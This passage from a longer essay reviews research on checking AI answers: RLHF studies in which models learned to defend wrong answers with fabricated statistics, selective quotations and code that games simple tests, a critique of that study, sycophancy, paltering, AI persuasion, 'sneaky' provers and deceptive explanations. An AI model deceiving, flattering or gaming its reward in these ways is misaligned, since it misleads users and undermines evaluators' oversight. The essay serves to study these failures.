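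Their example of how apparent variety can mislead is the mesosome, a structure that biologists reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and in bacteria prepared in several ways. Partly because of new preparation methods, most scientists eventually concluded that it was an artefact.

The thesis also has exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the user doesn't know which. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if it isn't, says "yes" 20% of the time. There are two ways to get two "yes" answers about the same claim:

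- **The same instrument twice.** If the claim is true, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 23.2%. If the claim is false, it is 0.8 × 0.2², or 3.2%. The likelihood ratio is 7.25.
- **Two separate instruments.** Each says "yes" with a probability of 36% if the claim is true and 16% if it is false. The ratio for one is 2.25, and for both it is 2.25², or about 5.1.

The repeated "yes" from one instrument is the stronger evidence here, because an instrument that answers at random would seldom give "yes" twice, so the repetition suggests that this one works. Two instruments give stronger evidence only if the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable instrument gives "no", is below one half. In this example the product is 0.64.

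Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable report can lower confidence. This can happen when an instrument of doubtful reliability reports that two different predictions of a hypothesis came true, though both were unlikely even if the hypothesis were right. The user begins to suspect that the instrument gives a favourable report on everything, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz asked about his cases.

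These results depend on how unreliable sources fail. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) finds that the thesis holds again if such sources are biased rather than random. Suppose an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer, with a 20% chance that it is "yes". Asking the same instrument again adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 2.25, while asking a second instrument still raises it to 5.1. Language models seem closer to this kind of instrument because their wrong answers often coincide, so a different kind of check is a better choice than repeating the question.

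The same paper found new exceptions when sources were only partly independent, but Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that they disappear with a better measure of partial independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, doubts that probabilistic independence captures useful variety and prefers an account based on eliminating rival explanations. Looking for rival explanations to eliminate is a practical way to choose the next check. If a rerun has shown that the AI didn't invent a number, another rerun adds little, but a new script can show whether the number came from a mistake in the old one.

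### Every test rests on assumptions

A sceptic could object that no evidence is fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain theoretical claims about such thermometers are true, whether or not the doctor is aware of them. All observations depend on theory in this sense.

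But the assumptions do no harm if they are correct, and they don't have to make a test circular. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that observations may always depend on some theory without depending on the theory they are testing. For Stegenga and Menon, an assumption shared by two lines of evidence is a problem only if there is a real chance it is wrong. Two instruments that both rely on well-established optics can still count as independent.

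Whether evidence is independent of an AI depends only on whether the AI can affect it. If an AI claims that a patient has a fever, a thermometer can provide independent evidence because it relies on physics that the AI can't change. That independence is much more doubtful if the same AI system also converts the sensor's signal into a temperature, since one fault could then produce both the claim and its confirmation.

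A check can also lose its independence by sharing a source with the AI, even if the AI has no access to the check. Suppose a chatbot learned a composer's birth year from an encyclopedia that gives the wrong one. A reader who looks up the chatbot's answer in that encyclopedia will find the same wrong year. The parish register of the composer's baptism could also be wrong, since the priest may have written down the wrong date, but the encyclopedia's mistake can't have affected it.

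## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

Preference training would weaken an AI's arguments as evidence if it made people accept more of the AI's wrong answers. Researchers can test this by showing people a model's answers from before and after the training and counting the wrong ones they accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test with reading questions and short programs, and people accepted far more wrong answers of both kinds after the training. Critics later found faults in how the team had trained its models, and the training went very differently once the critics fixed them.

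### An experiment on readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things a developer might reward: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how highly an automatic stand-in for that person scores it. Developers would like to reward correctness but usually train on the stand-in's scores, because asking a person about every answer costs too much. A model trained this way may learn to give wrong answers that also convince people, or it may only learn to exploit flaws in the stand-in that people don't share. An earlier summarising program, for example, scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries.

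The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then had the model choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, which has about 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

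The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. The team first trained them to imitate example answers, then trained them further using a stand-in for human judgement. For the reading questions, it tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of whether an answer presented with an argument was right, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

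The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it watched how its evaluators worked. The evaluators relied heavily on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The team therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Evaluators' verdicts correlated with this crude reward at 0.59, nearly as strongly as with each other's verdicts (0.63), but with true correctness at only 0.49.

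Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to the reading questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model, and they sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

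After training, evaluators approved 6.0 percentage points more of the reading answers when the reward model was based on judgements of arguments, and 9.4 points more when it was based on chatbot votes. They approved 14.3 points more of the programs. Correctness barely changed. The table shows how the evaluators' mistakes changed, and its last column is calculated from the false positive rates.

| Task and training reward | False positive rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Highest possible likelihood ratio of approval, before → after |
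|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Reading, chatbot votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. The last column assumes that evaluators accepted every correct answer, but they rejected some, so the real ratios were lower.

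In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, worse than a coin toss. If about half of the model's answers were right, the evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval had become weak evidence *against* an answer.

Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates also rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% and 76% in the two reading experiments and 90% among those judging programs, though the last figure is less certain because it comes from only 10 programmers.

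### How the wrong answers got past people

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly. One argument began by supporting option A and ended by supporting option B, and the evaluator noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fallacies were subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. On a question about redirecting money towards open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. In other cases it quoted fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so a reader could be misled even after finding the quotations in the passage.

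Independent evidence protects a verifier only if she has time to use it. The evaluators had the passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, let alone compare them with an argument, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's account of the passage.

The programmers did run tests, but this check failed for a different reason. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model had not been given those tests, but its training had favoured programs that pass simple tests, and evaluators wrote simple tests. Rewarding a model for passing one kind of check can therefore make other checks of that kind less independent.

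The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow them relied on testing instead. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Training that favours hard-to-find errors can produce all of this without any intention to deceive.

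For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the stand-ins for correctness. On the reading questions, though, the explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the training had rewarded only the choice of answer and so gave the models no incentive to persuade or explain.

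A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could not replace the evaluators' judgement. When Wen and colleagues tried one on the trained programming model, it did little better than guessing. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. They reran the reading task with the reward model based on chatbot votes and at first got the same pattern: the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. Then they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even before this training, the model chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that almost always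 gives the same letter is hardly using the story, and they found a likely reason for this in the code.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the argued answer from the model in training, but not the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut it to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions. It classified 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, as lacking enough information to settle the answer. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of these, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

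So the model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised one by checking it against the story. The model could improve almost only by sounding plausible. This matters because Wen and colleagues had presented their work as a study of a standard training process, unlike earlier studies that deliberately provoked misleading behaviour.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. Llama 2 could not process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the prompts, which now warned that a checker would mark any quotation that didn't match the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

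To find out which changes mattered, they restored the two faults, the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or the older prompts must therefore have contributed to the original pattern, which fits poorly with their statement that the faults were entirely responsible for it. They did not test the model and the prompts separately, partly because each run with full stories occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

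In this comparison, Chandna and colleagues counted a model as exploiting the reward if the reward rose while accuracy *fell*. This measure would miss a model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments for wrong answers become more persuasive, which is what Wen and colleagues warned about. Only a study with people could detect this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

In a reply that appears in full in a longer version of the critique, the original team says it deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate flawed human supervision. A reward model without the article stands in for people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. The team adds that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. It also says it never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model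 to deceive people, though it accepts that intentionality is a matter of degree.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in an appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model in training, which was given part of it, so few readers would have concluded from the table that the reward model wasn't given the passage.

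The defence is better for the reward model than for the shortened stories, because people who rate answers often lack the information to judge them. It is less clear what kind of human supervision the experiment imitates by hiding most of the text from the model that has to answer questions about it. Even so, the team's comparison with training on true correctness suggests that the model could learn something about the right answers when it was rewarded for them, if that comparison used the same shortened stories. The paper doesn't specify whether it did.

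The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The paper also discloses the weakness of the programming reward by describing the two easy tests and why the team chose them.

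The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. When neither the training reward nor readers can detect a certain kind of error, training can make answers with that error more convincing to real people. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that such an incentive exists. But the increases of 18 to 24 percentage points in the false positive rate are a poor estimate of the increase to expect from well-run commercial training, in which the model can normally read the material it is asked about.

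Their rerun also doesn't show whether better training makes wrong answers more convincing. A model that is right 72% of the time still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and without a new human study nobody knows whether people would accept those wrong answers more readily than before.

### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues distinguish raters hired by developers from users of a finished product. They consider the danger clearer with users, where they say it has already appeared in real systems. Developers can instruct hired raters to check facts, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up may just have enjoyed the answer.

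Both kinds of feedback can favour *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported it in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task, and examined existing human preference data for its source. A sycophantic assistant's agreement is weak evidence, much like ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz.

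The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 also shows how approval can mislead a developer. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model, and the results were good on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because users seemed to like the update.

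Because the training had also rewarded thumbs-up clicks, the user trial was likely to go well whether the model had become more useful or only more agreeable, so its good results couldn't show which had happened. The testers' unease was vaguer but more independent evidence. OpenAI later called the launch decision wrong and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

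OpenAI's account doesn't include a false positive rate, so it can't show how many more wrong claims users accepted. Flattering users is also a different fault from arguing convincingly for a false claim, although the same reward can encourage both.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines misleading language more directly. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, far more than before. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a test called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel" words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 10% and the other three by 4% to 6%. These figures describe what the model wrote, so they don't show how many readers believed it. The rise in paltering is a bad sign for anyone who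 checks claims one by one, because each sentence may pass the check.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), connects persuasion with accuracy. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments with 19 models that were instructed to change participants' minds on political issues. The researchers measured agreement with a political statement before and after each conversation. They also used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess more than 466,000 factual claims that the models made.

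One of their methods resembles preference training but uses changes in users' opinions instead of ratings. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. During new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the openly available models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. A small Llama model's average shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

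Prompts also affected persuasion. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight prompt strategies the researchers tested. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this strategy and fewer than 10 under the others. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

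The facts that persuaded people were also less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues report that where training or prompting made the models more persuasive, it also systematically made them less accurate. The number of facts in an argument is therefore a poor sign of its truth, at least when the AI is trying to persuade. A reader impressed by 25 supporting facts would do better to look up two or three of them.

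This evidence only partly applies to ordinary chatbots. The researchers told the models to persuade, which most users don't, and political opinions have no answer key, so false positives can't be counted. One comparison comes closer to everyday training. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o, of about the same size, differently after the initial stage, and their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than that. Later training can evidently change persuasiveness a great deal even when persuasion isn't its stated aim, though the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

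### Training for answers that people can check

One proposed remedy changes the reward so that a model gains by making its correct answers easy to verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, developed it at OpenAI. They adapted an earlier idea in which one model, the prover, writes a solution and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether it is correct. The training alternates between three tasks:

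- The small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to accept any neatly written solution, and the helpful prover might learn only to write neatly. Each time the sneaky prover finds a trick that fools the verifier, the verifier can train on examples of it and learn to reject them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions whose correctness shows in ways the sneaky prover can't easily imitate.

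During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, so work that a small model could check was also easier for people to check. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

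That second result supports the weaker reading of the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A model trained to get wrong answers past an automatic checker also got better at getting them past people, although here the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers. The result also limits the remedy, because the method produces one model whose solutions are easier to judge and another whose solutions are harder to judge. A reader benefits only if she has good reason to believe that a solution came from the helpful model.

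Training the verifier also requires known answers, so the method is hard to apply to questions that nobody can yet answer. Other training on checkable outcomes has the same limitation.

A model trained to be both correct and checkable gets fewer answers right than one trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator then learns to turn the solver's solution into a form that a weaker system can check.

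A translator could suit the model that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, which chose better answers but explained them poorly. But a translator will sometimes receive a wrong solution. If it explains that solution just as smoothly, the reader again faces a convincing wrong answer, so a translator should be judged partly by how often readers can find the mistake in its version of a wrong solution.

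## How people judge claims when they see the AI's explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading an AI's explanation with reading the source material as ways to check a claim. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. Half of the claims were true, and all came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people.

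The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One saw only the claims. The others also saw one of the following:

- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant
- ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation, which ChatGPT had based on the same ten paragraphs
- both the paragraphs and the explanation
- two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false

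On average, people who read the explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the paragraphs and 59% for those who saw only the claim. They took about one minute per claim, while readers of the paragraphs took two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and reading the explanation made people's judgments of those claims less accurate.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreeing with ChatGPT |
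|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.5 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. People who read the explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. When one of them agreed with ChatGPT, the probability that it was right rose only from 78% to about 83%, compared with about 86% when someone reached the same verdict from the paragraphs alone. Someone who always copied ChatGPT's verdict would have been right on 78% of the claims, more often than the people who read its explanations.

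People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim, written in flowery language, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised the time per claim to 2.7 minutes, but when ChatGPT was wrong, people still did worse than those who had only the paragraphs (43% correct against 54%). Si and colleagues conclude that the combination has no added benefit. The evidence for this is thin, because each group had 16 people and each figure for wrong verdicts rests on only about 70 judgements. The study also used GPT-3.5 from summer 2023. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these claims, but the remaining ones might be no easier to notice.

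### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In a study by Si and colleagues, one participant under-relied on ChatGPT when judging a false claim about a music room for prisoners in Alcatraz. ChatGPT had given the right answer, but the participant seemed to remember the room from a tour.

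An average over all claims hides the balance between these errors because it depends on how often the AI happened to be right in the experiment. Suppose people kept the habits in the table while the AI's accuracy changed:

| Share of AI verdicts that are right | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy with paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 67% |
| 70% | 71% | 72% |
| 95% | 84% | 78% |

Explanations help people more than sources do once the AI is right slightly more than 70% of the time. But in every row, readers catch only 35% of its mistakes. A developer could therefore improve the model, repeat the experiment and report that explanations now help more than sources, even though people were no better at noticing errors. For this reason, studies should report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

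Accurate AI fact-checks don't necessarily make people better at judging claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) report a randomised experiment on AI fact-checks of political headlines. The AI was good at identifying false headlines, but its fact-checks did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones, as Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. In some cases, people trusted true headlines less after seeing the fact-checks.

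### Explanations tied to the evidence

A newer experiment found no sign that explanations increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system built on Qwen2.5, an openly available 14-billion-parameter model, supplied a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. The verdict was right for half the claims. Participants could open, in the same window, the two documents the system had used. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

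One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. People used wrong advice 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with verdict explanations and 32% with uncertainty explanations. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The three groups used right advice 71% to 76% of the time.

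The two experiments used quite different explanations. In one, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph that gave a verdict and retold the evidence in its own words, and people in the explanation-only group could not see the original evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, each explanation had two or three numbered points. Each point identified a document, quoted or summarised part of it, and described how that part affected the verdict or the certainty. A reader who doubted a point could open the document it referred to with one click.

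But the format can't be the whole reason for the different results. Si and colleagues' combined group also had the evidence on screen, and the explanation cited specific paragraphs, yet they still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts. Those participants faced ten paragraphs averaging 188 words instead of two documents, and they had to answer "true" or "false". Warren and colleagues' participants could choose more research whenever they felt unsure, so 36% and 57% are hard to compare. They also saw that the system's certainty was below 50% for half of the claims, a warning that ChatGPT's readers didn't have. They used the system's advice 47% of the time in those cases and 63% of the time otherwise.

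The researchers originally asked for a true-or-false answer too, but they changed the question after a pilot study in which people often read the documents and ignored the AI. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants people to check evidence. Because of the change, though, the final experiment measured something narrower than whether people end up believing the truth.

The experiment has other limits. It can't show how much the documents protected people, because every group could open them. The researchers edited the explanations by hand and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a rise of a few percentage points in over-reliance.

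Extracts can also mislead. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document rejected this in a sentence beginning "No, a professor didn't say". The uncertainty explanation quoted a fragment from the middle of that sentence, without the "No", and presented it as agreeing with the claim. Readers could see the mistake only if they opened the document.

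### When does an explanation help?

In *In search of verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. A clear and even accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may not do this. Many tasks don't allow quick verification with any explanation, so Fok and Weld expect that explanations will rarely produce *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Si and colleagues' readers did not achieve this, with 74% accuracy against ChatGPT's 78%.

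Suppose an AI claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. If it explains that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the reader can check the claim in a minute by multiplying the two numbers, although finding them herself might have taken much longer. If it explains that the number resembles other non-primes, she still has to trust the AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answers easier to check. On this view, people who accept wrong answers may be making a reasonable choice, because careful checking takes effort and often gains them little. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem gives them no reason to check more carefully.

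The results of Warren and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Checking already took little effort for everyone, so an explanation could not make it much easier. The explanations do seem to have saved participants some reading. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations, but the groups relied on wrong advice about equally often.

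A larger experiment shows that people may not check even when checking is easy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. With or without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The explanations helped slightly on balance, but they also made people more confident in their answers whether or not Theta was right.

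Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could divide the two numbers, get about half, and see that the answer was wrong without any outside source. As Fok and Weld would predict, people agreed with the self-contradicting explanations less often than with the consistent ones (70% against 83%), but 70% is still high when the explanations themselves show that the answers are wrong.

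The effort of checking may account for some of this. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75 regardless of accuracy, so participants earned nothing extra for doing the division. But the lack of a financial incentive can't be the full explanation, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and still accepted many wrong answers. Links to sources reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers, although most participants never clicked one.

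### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Some explanations are useful even though the reader can't verify anything in them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Most lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves, so they had to judge mainly by the explanations, which came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

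The researchers measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers read from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models contained useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

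A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were most confident after a long explanation and least confident after none, but longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, a difference the researchers didn't consider meaningful.

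The phrases strongly affected people's estimates, which were lower when the model wrote that it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations.

This is a partial exception to Fok and Weld's thesis, because "I am not sure" helps a reader judge an answer without letting her verify it, provided the AI uses the phrase when it is more likely to be wrong. But the matching phrases didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. People could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with, because they didn't know the subject. Someone who could look answers up would benefit more, since she would know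 which ones to check first.

*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* reports that wrong AI labels misled online workers, but that the workers were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the AI. Checking claims that people accepted with some unease might therefore catch some of these errors.

### When the AI argues for a falsehood

The explanations so far were wrong because the AI had made a mistake, or because researchers wanted examples of such mistakes. Other experiments test what happens when someone uses an AI to defend a falsehood. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and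 could revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, already an old model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because", and the researchers selected the best results.

Explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more than wrong verdicts alone did, and more than honest explanations did. Neither scoring well on a test of resisting intuitive answers nor distrusting AI reliably protected people. But they found an explanation less credible when its premises didn't support the verdict, which is another flaw a reader can detect without looking anything up.

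At least one item in the study looks faulty. The study lists the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used the item in this form, it counted people who believed a true explanation as deceived. A few such items could make deceptive explanations seem more persuasive than they are.

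Evidence from newer models supports a similar conclusion, though less strongly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

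This weakens the hope that true claims are easier to argue for, but the true side had some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy theory caused more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for it. Arguments against the theory also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for it had little effect.

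### AI against expert persuaders

People already face skilled human persuaders, so it matters whether AI is harder to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The main experiments measured how far a human or an AI could shift participants' agreement with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100.

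The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They used about 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. In a separate experiment on real donations to Save the Children, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

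These results weaken the inference that whoever argues better probably knows more, which Goldman considered reasonable for human experts. The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A reader checking each factual claim would fall behind the AI much sooner than behind a debater.

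Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. The debaters had shifted opinions by nearly 10 points compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

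## Arguments challenged by an opposing AI

Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders had no opponent. If a second AI is rewarded for exposing faults in the first one's argument, the verifier still judges arguments, but she no longer has to find every fault herself. This check falls between independent evidence and the AI's own justifications, because an objection from the second AI is only another AI's argument but may lead her to evidence that the first AI left out.

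Researchers, who usually call the verifier a judge, have compared three arrangements:

- In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge can usually question it.
- In *debate*, two AIs argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments.
- In *critique*, one AI lists faults in another's work without having to defend a rival answer.

### Judges who could not read the story

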